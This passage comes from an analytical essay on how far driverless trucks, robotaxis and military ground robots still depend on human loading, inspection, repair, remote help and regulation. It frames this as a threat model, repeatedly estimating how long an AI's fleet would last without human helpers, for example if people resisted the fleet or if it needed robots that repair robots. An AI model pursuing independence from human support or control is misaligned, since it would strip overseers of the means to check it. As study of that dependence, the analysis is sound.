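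Human-driven trucks have the same circular dependence, but it rarely causes trouble because depots keep parts in stock. A driverless fleet could store several months of parts at each depot, so that the depot could keep operating through a long interruption in deliveries.

Restarting a fleet that had stopped completely would be much harder. If every truck in Phoenix needed a computer from a warehouse in Dallas, none of them could fetch it. The operator could guard against this by keeping a few complete trucks parked and ready, much as electricity grid operators keep some plants that can start without outside power.

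But reserve trucks wouldn't help once the warehouses were empty. New parts would have to come from factories that need their own deliveries of chemicals, metals and replacement machines, often from overseas. Trucks could carry capacitors from a factory in Japan to the nearest port or airport, but a ship or plane would have to carry them to Texas.

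## Terminals, loading and inspection in driverless trucking

Once spare parts have reached Texas, a driverless truck can carry them between cities, but people still load it. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, writes that trucking looks straightforward to automate because it "mostly involves driving down the highway along a known route". Companies have automated the highway driving, but people still do most of the work at both ends, and freight can't leave the factory without that work.

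### One load from factory to warehouse

In hub-to-hub trucking, driverless trucks cover the highway between two terminals, and human drivers make the short local trips at each end, which the industry calls drayage.

Suppose a factory in Dallas sends 26 pallets of driving computers to a warehouse in Houston. A forklift operator loads the pallets into a trailer. A local driver then backs a tractor, the front part of the truck, under the trailer, hauls the trailer to a terminal near the highway and leaves it there.

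At the terminal, a driverless tractor backs under the trailer, and a steel pin on the trailer slides into a slot on the tractor and locks by itself. A person then connects two air hoses for the brakes and an electrical cable, winds up the legs the trailer was standing on and checks that the lock has closed. After someone inspects the truck, it drives to Houston in about four hours. There, a second local driver takes the trailer to the warehouse, opens the trailer's doors and backs it up to the dock, where another forklift operator unloads it.

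The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Step | Who does it | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Loading 26 pallets | Forklift operator | 40 minutes |
| Trip to the first terminal | Local driver | 60 minutes |
| Coupling to the driverless tractor | Terminal staff | 10 minutes |
| Inspection | Trained inspector | 30 minutes |
| 240 miles of highway | Nobody on board | None, apart from remote assistance |
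| Uncoupling | Terminal staff | 10 minutes |
| Trip to the warehouse | Local driver | 60 minutes |
| Unloading | Forklift operator | 40 minutes |
| Total | | 250 minutes |

On this route, the driving system saves about four hours of human driving and leaves slightly more than four hours of other human work. Between Fort Worth and Phoenix, it would save about 17 hours of driving and leave the same amount of other work, which helps explain why companies like long routes. But the fleet still depends on people just as much on a longer route, because someone has to load the trailer before it can leave.

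### Who runs driverless trucks

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. A couple of weeks later its business partner Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, asked for observers to return to the cabs, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora's system still did the driving after they returned. In July 2026 Paccar's chief executive said the company didn't plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks yet.

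In July, Aurora (2026) announced that it had deployed a second fleet, this one based on an International model, with nobody behind the wheel.

Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports that only ten of its trucks were running driverless in December 2025, and that the company then cut the number for a while. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) puts the driverless fleet at 109 in April, but FMCSA's notice, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), gives 109 as the number of heavy trucks Aurora had, not the number running driverless.

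Aurora's target of 200 trucks by the end of 2026 also looks ambitious. According to Land Line, in late October it had just over 20 new trucks built and about to join the fleet, and it expected to reach 20 a week in early December. Four weeks at that rate would add 80 trucks. Late hardware deliveries and quality checks had slowed assembly, according to finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026).

Aurora now mostly sells complete haulage and runs its own terminals. It wants carriers to own the trucks and pay for the driving system from 2027. The carriers' yard staff would presumably then do more of the handling. Hirschbach, a Midwestern carrier, has signed a memorandum of understanding for 500 trucks, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

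Kodiak had delivered 37 trucks by the end of September, according to Benzinga's *Kodiak AI Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Its main driverless customer is Atlas, which supplies sand to oil wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. The trucks run with nobody in the cab, mostly on private roads. Kodiak AI (2026) says they now collect sand from two points along Atlas's 42-mile conveyor belt.

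Kodiak still had a person on board on public highways at the time of the call. Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027* (2026) reports that a safety observer rode along on more than 1,300 loads for IKEA over four years. Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026 but first had to finish its safety assessments for highway driving. The driverless service would start with five trucks on 219 miles of the highway between Dallas and Houston. This stretch is only part of IKEA's route from a distribution centre in Baytown to a store in Frisco, so people would presumably drive the rest.

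Volvo plans to start driverless operations with Aurora's system in early 2027. In China, Pony.ai has worked on convoys in which a person rides in the first truck and driverless trucks follow. Neolix and other Chinese companies also run thousands of small driverless delivery vans, which people load and unload just as they do trucks. These vans are probably a better guide to the future of local trips than driverless trucking in Texas.

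### The inspection before departure

A human driver checks the truck before setting off. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), an association of the officials who inspect trucks in North America, has designed a stricter check for trucks without drivers. Employees of the trucking company carry it out before dispatch and again at set intervals during the trip, according to FleetOwner's *CVSA approves new inspection regime for autonomous trucks*.

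A driverless truck must have no defects when it leaves, so the company must first repair any that the inspector finds (Sova, 2023, *CVSA Enhanced Inspections for AV Trucks*). The inspection standard has ten sections on the vehicle and one on how well the cargo is secured, and inspectors take a 40-hour course with a written and a practical exam (Sova, 2024).

On the road, the truck wirelessly signals to officials that it passed inspection, that its driving system is working and that it is inside its operational design domain. It can then drive past fixed inspection stations. Officers are supposed to stop it only if they notice an imminent hazard.

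In a 2023 pilot with Kodiak, each inspection result was valid for 24 hours, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak, Drivewyze Piloting New Autonomous Truck Inspection Program* (2023). That covers one trip from Fort Worth to Phoenix but not the return. If 200 trucks each had one 30-minute inspection a day, the inspections would take about 13 eight-hour shifts. A truck that collected a new trailer every four hours would probably need more inspection time, because somebody would have to check each trailer.

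Trucks need an inspection before they leave partly because the law requires it. Without enforcement, a truck could leave uninspected, and on most days nothing would happen. In CVSA's annual roadside checks of ordinary trucks, inspectors typically order about one vehicle in five off the road until it is repaired. Serious defects are therefore common, but trucks can keep driving with them, at least for a while.

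Sensors could do some of the inspector's work. Trucks can already measure their tyre pressure and detect air leaks, and a camera gate can photograph the tyres as the truck drives through. A cracked bracket or a loose strap is harder for sensors to find. An operator could also skip the inspection and accept more breakdowns.

### A blown tyre, a shifted load and a police stop

If a tyre bursts, a driverless truck should detect the loss of pressure and stop on the shoulder. A human driver would then have ten minutes to put out three warning triangles, one 10 feet behind the truck, one 100 feet behind it and one 100 feet ahead. The driverless truck switches on its beacons instead. FMCSA accepted that beacons may not work if the truck is lying on its side, but noted that triangles can also fall over.

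Either truck then needs a mechanic, since drivers rarely change heavy truck tyres themselves. A human driver can still look at the damage and decide whether the truck can crawl to the next exit.

Aurora's application for the beacon exemption gives a rough idea of how often trucks stop like this. Over three months, 34 of its trucks drove more than 500,000 miles, and their beacons were on for nearly 10 hours in total. If the average stop lasted half an hour, there were about 20 stops, or one every 25,000 miles, compared with one every 100,000 miles if the average was two hours.

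Aurora's driverless trucks for the carrier Werner average just over 4,000 miles a week. If no truck recovered from a roadside stop, half of them would be stranded after about four weeks under the first assumption and 17 weeks under the second. Some trucks would get going again without help, so it should take longer than that. But a person was on board for many of the 500,000 miles and might have prevented some stops.

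A shifted load is harder to detect. Federal rules require human drivers to check their cargo within the first 50 miles, and then at least every 150 miles or three hours, which means about seven checks on a 1,000-mile trip. The rules exempt drivers who have been ordered not to open a sealed trailer, so a truck full of sealed pallets loses little by having no driver to check the cargo. But on a flatbed carrying a chained-down transformer, a driver can tighten a loose chain. A driverless truck might detect that it was leaning or that one axle had become heavier, but somebody would have to come out and secure the load.

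CVSA's scheme requires a driverless truck to respond when an officer tries to pull it over, according to The Trucker. The officer can then speak to the operator's remote staff by phone. If the officer finds a broken light, a person has to fix it before the truck leaves. There would be no police stops if there were no people, but if people were resisting the fleet, they could pose as police and stop a working truck.

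### Could trucks go from door to door?

Aurora said in May that it expected to earn most of its 2026 revenue from trips between customers' own sites. It had already begun supervised trips for several customers, including one from a sand mine in Monahans, Texas, and was preparing to drive inside the yards of Hirschbach, Werner and the sand haulier Detmar. It was also testing weigh stations and refuelling stops with a person on board.

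Driverless door-to-door trips would eliminate the two local drivers listed in the table and cut the human work from 250 minutes to 130. Some carriers want to keep the local work for people. Value Truck plans to use Aurora on two long routes and move its own drivers to local freight, according to Aurora. McLane, which supplies restaurants, also wants its drivers to concentrate on the last mile. Drivers on such routes often carry the boxes into the kitchen too.

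Driving at either end of a trip is probably easier to automate than the other work there, since robotaxis already handle city streets. In 2021 Gatik, an American company, ran small driverless trucks on a fixed seven-mile route between two Walmart sites in Arkansas, but Walmart's staff still handled the groceries.

### Coupling without hands

Machines can also do the coupling. Jost, a German manufacturer, sells a coupling that connects the air and electrical lines as the tractor backs under the trailer, and has a motor to raise the trailer's legs. Its main limit is that the trailer needs a matching plug. Outrider, a company in Colorado, puts a robot arm on yard trucks to connect the air line on ordinary trailers.

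An operator that hauls for thousands of customers can't easily refit all their trailers, but a fleet that moved only its own freight could refit its own. It could also avoid the problem by keeping each tractor coupled to the same trailer and having it wait while somebody loaded the trailer. Today that wastes an expensive truck's time, but a 40-minute wait would be a minor drawback if labour were unavailable.

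### Robots at the loading dock

Stretch, a wheeled robot from Boston Dynamics, drives into a trailer and lifts boxes out with suction cups. It can lift about 23 kilograms. The delivery company DHL says Stretch unloads up to 700 boxes an hour. At that rate, a trailer with 1,500 loose boxes would take just over two hours.

A few awkward boxes could matter more than how fast the robot unloads. If the robot failed on one box in 500, a person would have to handle three boxes in each trailer. A fallen box can also block everything behind it, so one failure near the doors could leave the trailer nearly full. A second robot that could push, drag or cut open a stuck box would help, as long as the owner of the goods accepted some damage.

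Pallets are easier for machines to handle because they are roughly the same size and have slots for the forks. Driverless forklifts already move them in warehouses. Some factories use trailers with conveyor floors, which can move a whole load on or off in a few minutes. These systems need special trailers and docks at both ends, so they suit a truck that shuttles between the same two buildings.

Cranes can do the same job with containers. At the port of Rotterdam, driverless vehicles have carried containers between cranes since 1993. People still often remove the metal locks that hold the containers together on the ship.

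Sand may be the easiest cargo to load and unload, because it can fall into the truck from a hopper and out through a gate underneath. Kodiak's success hauling sand in the Permian Basin is therefore weak evidence about loading other cargo, though it is good evidence about driving on rough roads.

### Chips, diesel and spare parts

The goods an AI would most need to move differ a lot in how much handling they require. Chips are probably the easiest, because they are small and a factory can seal them on standard pallets that a driverless forklift can carry. A finished server rack can weigh more than a tonne, but it also travels on a pallet. Unloading it would be much simpler than installing it and connecting its cooling pipes.

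Loading diesel doesn't require a forklift, but somebody has to connect the tanker's hoses. The rules are also stricter. Aurora's application asked for permission to use the beacons on tank vehicles, but not for loads that would require a human driver to have a hazardous materials endorsement, which excludes diesel but not milk. If nobody enforced the rules, connecting the hoses would be the only remaining obstacle, and a robot could probably do that, just as it could connect a truck's fuel nozzle.

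Spare parts are the hardest freight for robots to handle. One shipment might contain a windscreen, a bag of bolts, a lidar and four truck tyres. At 50 kilograms each, the tyres weigh more than twice what the Stretch robot can lift, and the bolts may be at the bottom of a box with 30 other things. A fleet could simplify this by packing every part in a standard bin and putting the bins on pallets. But a robot or person would still have to pack the bins, and warehouses already hold millions of parts in whatever boxes the manufacturers chose.

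### The first trip

If everybody at the terminals and docks left at noon, the trucks already on the highway would keep going. Those between Dallas and Houston would arrive by about 4 PM, and the last truck from Fort Worth to Phoenix would arrive early the next morning. They would then wait with full trailers. Kodiak's sand trucks would need another load sooner, since they delivered about one load per two hours of paid driving in the third quarter.

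The time to failure is therefore one trip, shorter than for nearly every other support. In the invented example, the fleet lasted two days before it ran out of remote advice. If the example had included loading, the fleet would have lasted a few hours.

Automatic coupling would help only until the fleet had moved the trailers people had already loaded. If 200 trucks had 600 loaded trailers waiting, each could make three trips. On the Dallas–Houston route those trips would take about half a day, and the trailers would still need unloading when they arrived. Without machines to load and unload trailers, the fleet would run out of freight it could move before it ran short of fuel or tyres.

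A small number of helpers could also keep a fleet going. At 250 minutes of work per load, about 100 people a day could handle one load for each of 200 trucks, or a little over 50 people if the trucks drove from door to door. The helpers would have to be at the right docks unless they could drive the forklifts by remote control.

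## Military vehicles designed for damaged roads and jammed radio

For more than 20 years, armies have tried to build driverless vehicles that can travel without usable roads, satellite signals or phone networks. These vehicles are the closest thing to a test of driving without civilian support, because an enemy may destroy the roads and jam the radio. But soldiers still load, fuel and repair them, and often steer them.

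### Finding a position without satellites

A GPS receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a nearby transmitter can drown them out. GPS also depends on American military controllers, who send each satellite new clock and orbit data about once a day. Without these updates, a receiver's error would probably grow from a few metres to hundreds of metres over weeks or months.

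A vehicle can measure its own motion instead. An inertial measurement unit contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, which sense how the vehicle is accelerating and turning. A computer adds up the accelerations to get the speed, then adds up the speeds to get the distance. Nobody can jam this, but small errors build up. If an accelerometer reads b metres per second squared too high, the position error after t seconds is:

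error = ½ × b × t²

If b is 0.001, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the error is about 2 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten.

Lidar makes the error grow much more slowly. The software compares the positions of rocks and trees in each scan with those in earlier scans to work out how far the vehicle has moved. But *Odyssey* (2025), a set of driving recordings for testing such methods, notes that errors accumulate even when lidar and inertial sensors work together. If the drift were 0.5% of the distance travelled, a vehicle would be 50 metres off after 10 kilometres. It might miss a bridge, but it could still steer around a rock because it measures the rock's position relative to itself.

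To correct the drift, the vehicle needs something fixed to compare with its surroundings. *Road Similarity-Based BEV-Satellite Image Matching for UGV Localization* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a satellite photograph. The software builds an overhead picture of the ground from lidar and camera data and searches for the best match in the photograph. Over a 10-kilometre test, the average error was 3.41 metres and did not keep growing. That is accurate enough to find a depot. The vehicle needs no satellite signal during the trip, but somebody has to supply the photograph beforehand.

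Dust and fog can blind a lidar. Radar works better in these conditions, but researchers know less about how well it tracks a vehicle's position off-road, where the vehicle pitches and rolls and the radar picks up reflections from the ground (Kolhe, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Pushing Radar Odometry Beyond the Pavement*).

Off-road research vehicles often still use some of the supports they seem to do without. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that tracks its motion with on-board sensors but corrects its position with a stored map or precise satellite positioning. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size vehicle had satellite positioning accurate to about 4 centimetres, a survey of the terrain and obstacles, and a safety driver on board. Those tests were of vehicle control on rough ground, so they are not evidence that the vehicle could find its own way.

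### Judging which ground a vehicle can cross

Off-road driving software has to identify which ground is safe. A simple rule is to avoid anything tall or steep, but this makes the vehicle stop for long grass it could easily push through.

Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, trained software to make this judgement from about four hours of expert driving. The vehicle builds a map of the 100 by 100 metres around it, and a neural network gives each 40-centimetre square a penalty and a speed limit. Training adjusts the penalties until the route with the lowest total resembles the one the expert took. If the expert drove through grass and around rocks, grass ends up with a low penalty and rocks with a high one, although nobody has labelled either. The network also learns to predict what is behind a bush, because later scans from the same drive show what was there.

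Four versions of the system were tested on a snowy 1.4-kilometre course with vegetation and traffic cones. The most cautious version, which penalizes uncertain ground more heavily, hit nothing and averaged 10 mph, but a safety operator still had to take over once by remote control. A simpler version without training on hidden ground needed four takeovers.

These counts are too small to rank the versions with much confidence. The course was deliberately hard, but at one takeover per 1.4 kilometres, a truck would need about 1,150 takeovers to cover the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix.

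### From the Grand Challenge to RACER

In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, challenged teams to send driverless vehicles across 240 kilometres of desert between Los Angeles and Las Vegas, as *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) recounts. None got further than about 12 kilometres. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 212-kilometre desert course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours, averaging about 31 km/h. The organisers gave the teams the route as a list of satellite coordinates two hours before the start, so the cars had to avoid obstacles but didn't have to choose the route.

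Stanley slowed down after it hit a bump. The method in *A Self-Supervised Terrain Roughness Estimator for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2012) predicts bumps before the car reaches them. It learns by pairing laser measurements of the ground with the shock recorded when the car drove over it. Ten miles of the race provided 11,470 examples.

DARPA began its RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency) in 2021. Earlier military systems had averaged no more than 2.5 metres per second (less than 6 mph) on complex off-road ground, according to DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020). The new vehicles were supposed to keep up with an Abrams tank. In AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*, the programme's manager, Stuart Young, put the tank's average speed at about 17 mph. He also said that even the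 best maps his team could get lacked enough detail, so the vehicles did all their sensing on board.

In March 2023, the teams' vehicles drove 246 miles in 24.6 hours in the Mojave Desert, according to DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023). They averaged 10 mph, nearly twice the old limit but well below the tank's speed. Nobody was on board, but a safety operator followed in another vehicle.

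A test in Texas later that year is better evidence about maps. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports that the teams had no earlier sensor data from the site and had not practiced there. Their two-ton vehicles still covered more than 150 miles in more than 30 runs, at up to 30 mph, and did as well at night as by day. A 12-ton tracked vehicle also drove more than 30 miles, but only by following a set route.

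When the programme ended, DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) claimed that its software could drive "independent of GPS or pre-mapped routes". It also quotes Young's weaker claim that RACER was "decreasing reliance" on them. It says the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in autumn 2025, but gives no distances or failure counts. Because DARPA was describing its own programme, an independent test report would be much better evidence of reliability.

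Each vehicle carries several graphics processors and collects four terabytes of sensor data an hour (DARPA, 2022). Adapting the software to new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks, according to Young, but somebody still has to retrain it.

### The US Army's driverless convoys

The US Army's supply programmes have been slower and more troubled. In 2011 the Army cancelled a navigation system for robotic vehicles after years of work. Roadside bomb attacks on supply trucks in Iraq and Afghanistan prompted it to start another programme in 2017. A soldier would drive the first truck, and up to nine driverless trucks would follow, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping*.

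Following a soldier's vehicle is an easier task than RACER's because the soldier chooses the route and judges the ground. It could replace nine drivers out of ten, but the convoy can't leave without the soldier driving in front.

By 2021, one transport company had 60 of these systems to test. Two years later, the Army closed the programme and began turning the trucks back into ordinary ones, according to Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023). One contractor, Robotic Research, received $53.1 million for the last 60 months of work. An Army officer in Forterra's *Army Sees Progress with Leader-Follower Vehicle Technology* cites more than 3,000 miles of robotics testing at one exercise, a distance that a highway truck driving 100,000 miles a year covers in about 11 days.

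The Army then looked for a commercial system, choosing three companies in 2023 and narrowing them to two by February 2025, when Breaking Defense reported that a stalled defence budget could delay the next tests. A general said she expected Army truck companies to be able to move 50% more, a figure that did not come from tests. The Army has since chosen Carnegie Robotics and aims to give a unit its first prototypes by the middle of fiscal year 2027, around spring, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*.

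Ten years after the programme began in 2017, the Army will still be testing prototypes. Press accounts cite budgets and the switch to commercial technology as reasons for the delays. They don't include the trucks' failure rates, so it's hard to tell how much technical problems contributed.

Soldiers would still do the physical work. The Army's trucks have a hydraulic arm that can pull a loaded platform on board without a forklift, but somebody has to put the cargo on the platform and tie it down.

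### Supply robots in Ukraine

Ukraine uses unmanned ground vehicles on a much larger scale. Trucks bring supplies to a point behind the front, and small robots carry some of the supplies across the last, most dangerous stretch. Robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 19,969 in July, according to defence ministry figures in *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026). UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* puts the August total, which also includes combat missions, at more than 25,000.

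The ministry counts only completed missions, so these figures don't give a success rate. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes the rescue of a soldier trapped for 33 days. Six robots were destroyed on the way to him, and the seventh brought him back. Bidochko also cites a robot manufacturer's chief executive, who said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five robots a day.

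We can make a rough guess at the loss rate from her figures. Another brigade's robots delivered 300 tons in January 2026. Robots carry 200–300 kilograms at a time, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026), so this would have taken about 1,200 trips. If that brigade also lost two to five robots a day, it lost one every 8 to 20 trips. The two brigades may differ a lot, though, so the true rate could easily be outside this range.

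Ukraine's counts of the Russian robots it has hit are no more useful, because they don't show how many Russia sent out, so we can't calculate a loss rate. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) claimed in September 2026 that over 3,000 had been hit since January. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the claim had passed 4,000 by November, while the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 was only 3,213. The lower figure may leave out robots that were only damaged.

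People steer most of these vehicles. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that the robots keep soldiers out of danger but don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. Bidochko says each additional drone generally needs another operator. A robot may be stranded in a crater or on an exposed road if its video link breaks, so operators switch between radio, satellite internet and fibre-optic cable.

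A soldier cited by the Lowy Institute said that one robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours per trip. If one operator steered it throughout, moving about 250 kilograms took more of a person's time than driving 20 tonnes from Dallas to Houston. Using the robot is still far less work than carrying the same supplies on foot.

The robots also need frequent physical help. One armed robot held a position for 45 days in late 2025, but it needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. Without soldiers to service it, the robot would therefore have failed within about two days, and much sooner if its operator had left too.

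### What the vehicles did without

The table separates the supports each programme removed from the work people still did.

| Programme | What the vehicles did without | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | Drivers, remote steering, paved roads | Set the satellite route, prepared and recovered the cars |
| RACER | Drivers, roads, detailed maps and, by DARPA's account, GPS | Supervised tests, retrained software, fuelled, repaired and recovered vehicles |
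| Army convoys | Drivers in up to nine trucks out of ten | Drove the first truck, loaded, fuelled and repaired |
| Ukraine's supply robots | Drivers on board, good roads | Steered by remote control, loaded, recharged, repaired and replaced robots |

RACER removed the most driving supports, but its published tests cover only a few hundred miles. Ukraine's robots have made over 100,000 trips under fire, but most of them need a human operator connected by radio or cable. These trips therefore provide plenty of evidence about carrying supplies over bad ground, but very little about driving without live help.

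None of these programmes tested what happens when people stop doing the physical work. To test that, an army would have to leave a group of vehicles with fuel and spare parts, send every soldier away and count the deliveries the vehicles made over the next month.

### Speed, cost and the amount of freight

Driving without roads and maps is slow. At RACER's 10 mph, the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix would take 100 hours instead of about 17, so a fleet would need roughly six times as many trucks to move the same freight. The extra sensors and computers also cost money. RAND notes that putting enough processing power on the vehicle makes it considerably more expensive and complex, while processing the data elsewhere means the vehicle still depends on a radio link.

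Short military trips may be weak evidence about moving freight in bulk, because they move small loads over short distances. If each of Ukraine's 25,000 missions in August had carried 300 kilograms for 20 kilometres, the total would have been 150,000 tonne-kilometres (one tonne-kilometre is one tonne moved one kilometre). A single highway truck that carries 20 tonnes and drives 100,000 miles a year does about 268,000 tonne-kilometres in a month.

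Small payloads would limit chip deliveries less than fuel deliveries. A 250-kilogram load could include a couple of hundred AI processor cards, but the same weight of diesel would fill less than a third of a highway truck's tank.

A freight fleet might also need to leave the road only occasionally. Suppose a flood has washed out five miles of the highway between Dallas and Houston. Crossing that stretch at 10 mph would take 30 minutes instead of five, adding 25 minutes to a four-hour trip. The fleet would keep nearly all of its capacity if its trucks could cross the ground.

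A loaded highway truck can weigh 36 tonnes, three times as much as RACER's heavy vehicle, and its narrow tyres would sink into mud that a tracked vehicle could cross. A fleet could use military trucks built for rough ground, but they carry less and burn more fuel. If a truck got stuck, a recovery vehicle would have to pull it out, and somebody would usually have to attach the cable.

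## Whether the dependence is a design choice or a deep constraint

Armies may use soldiers to attach recovery cables to stuck trucks because no machine can do it, or because nobody has had a good reason to build one that can. An AI that had lost its human helpers might be able to build a machine that engineers already understand, but it would have much less chance of inventing a new kind before its fleet stopped.

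Relying on people for a task is a design choice if a company could pay to replace them with known technology and still compete. It is a deep constraint if replacing them needs a capability that nobody has shown. In between are tasks that machines could do, but nobody pays for the machines while labor is cheap.

Relying on people to set out warning triangles was a design choice, because beacons on a truck's cab could do the same job for little money. Robots can plug in robotaxis, but people still do it because they cost less. Relying on people to trace a loose wire behind a door panel looks like a deep constraint, because nobody appears to have shown a robot that can do it on ordinary cars.

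Whether a cost is acceptable depends on the alternative. Paying depot staff $30 an hour to plug in Waymo's cars costs about $180 per car per year. If a charging robot cost $1,000 per car per year, wages would have to reach about $167 an hour before the robot saved money. An operator who couldn't hire anyone at any wage would find the robot cheap, but could use it only if someone had already built it.

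What counts as showing a capability is also debatable. A video of a robot doing a task once is weak evidence, while a published record of it doing the task for months in ordinary working conditions, with a count of how often people stepped in, is much better. Few of the machines that could support a driverless fleet have such a record.

### Did regulators make the cars need a link?

Billy Riggs, the engineering professor who said that Waymo's cars could have pulled over without cellular service, partly blamed regulators for the trouble in San Francisco's blackout. "We required there to be a 5G connection," he told CBS News, and so "we set ourselves up for failure". If he is right, the data link is a design choice, because regulators could drop the requirement.

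Rules California adopted in 2018 required companies to certify that a driverless vehicle had a communication link to a remote operator, according to CalChamber's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Order to Adopt* defined this operator as a licensed person who engages and monitors the vehicle and can talk to its occupants. The definition allowed, but didn't require, the operator to be able to drive the vehicle or bring it to a safe stop.

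In April 2026, California approved a full revision of its autonomous vehicle rules that also opened its roads to heavy driverless trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). For commercial service, California DMV's revised *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a link through which the vehicle can request and receive remote support and report its location and status. The company must monitor the link continuously and have a redundant network. The clause doesn't mention 5G, so a company could presumably use another kind of connection.

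The clause requires the company to describe its backups, what the driving system can do without the link, and what staff will do if the car reaches a minimal risk condition, but it doesn't require a car to stop when the link fails. A separate clause covers controlled stops, including moving out of the traffic lanes where practicable. That clause applies when the driving system fails in a way that endangers people, so it doesn't obviously cover a car that has lost its link but whose driving system still works.

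Under the rules, then, a company could propose cars that finish their trips without a connection. The department might not approve them, and it can revoke a permit if it finds an "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. A cautious company might therefore stop its cars when they lose their connection, even though the rules don't require it.

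Riggs is right that the law required a link, but the 2026 text doesn't support his claim about 5G. He also assumes that the cars lost their connection, whereas Waymo's account and most of the evidence suggest the cause was too many requests.

A bigger problem is that if all 829 cars in the blackout area had parked at the kerb, ambulances could have got through more easily, but the cars would have carried no passengers. Suppose an outage lasts six hours and each trip takes 20 minutes. A car that pulls over as soon as the outage starts completes no trips, one that finishes its current trip first completes one, and one that follows a stored timetable, like a bus, could complete up to 18.

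The timetable needs no new technology, though it would suit trucks with standing orders better than taxis. The link is therefore probably a design choice for trucks, but the ability to pull over is only a small part of the evidence.

The redundancy requirement makes a lost connection less likely, but the fleet still depends on people. A car that can switch between two phone companies' networks stays connected if one fails, but technicians maintain both, and both may lose power in the same blackout.

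### People required by law

The 2026 rules also require people directly. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote assistant as a "natural person" and requires that person to hold a valid driver's licence. The same requirements apply to commercial service. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department matched its definition to J3016 after companies complained that the draft departed from industry standards.

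It is unclear how these rules would treat an AI that answered the cars' questions. The AI wouldn't be a remote assistant, but the company might argue that it was part of the driving system. Either way, the company would still need people to answer the phone, because robotaxi companies have had to certify since July 2026 that staff will answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, had objected that the draft largely repeated the wording of the state law behind this requirement and left out details needed to make companies comply.

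The rules also allow a driverless truck to detour around a blocked road only when it needs to keep moving for safety, not for commercial reasons. An operator that ignored the law could send its trucks down any road strong enough to carry them. All of these legal requirements are design choices that would disappear if nobody enforced the rules.

### The last few per cent of a job

The case for a deep constraint is stronger for physical work. Lee expects people to keep doing the last 1% to 5% of many jobs, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it when it breaks.

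The dependence on people could last because the incentive to automate shrinks as the remaining work gets harder. Suppose unloading trucks at a large warehouse takes 10,000 hours of work a year at $30 an hour, or $300,000. A machine that does 99% of the work saves $297,000. A second machine for the last 1% would save only $3,000, and it would probably be harder to build because the first machine already handles the easy boxes.

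The incentive is larger if many sites have the same leftover task. Ten thousand such warehouses would together save up to $30 million a year, which might justify developing a machine that costs well under $3,000 a year to own. The argument is therefore weaker for a common task, such as picking up a fallen box, than for hundreds of rare tasks that each need a different solution.

Replacing Waymo's remote staff with AI would also save little. If about 300 people cost $40,000 a year each, which is a guess, an AI adviser that replaced them all and cost nothing to run would save about 58 cents a ride.

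Lee's favourite precedent is Starship, whose delivery robots carry food along pavements at four miles an hour. He saw them at George Mason University and thought they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still far from widespread. Lee suspects that reliability, repair labour and thin profit margins slowed their spread, and he doesn't think they needed any major hardware breakthrough.

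Because the robots worked, this precedent is better evidence that the dependence remains because nobody has paid to remove it than that it is a deep constraint. It also shows that a working machine can take years to come into wide use, which would be a serious problem for an AI that needed thousands of them quickly.

Lee's point about repairs is harder to answer. He argues that a humanoid robot isn't economically viable if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory. It is usually cheaper to bolt a simpler robot to the floor and have a person put the box of parts beside it.

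But he concedes that if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, it could use robots that broke down weekly by constantly repairing or replacing them. If each robot worked 100 hours between breakdowns and another robot took 10 hours to repair it, repairs would use about a tenth of the robots' working time. That would be a terrible business today, but it could keep a fleet supplied. It would require robots that can repair other robots, and a supply of elbow motors.

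### People as the backup

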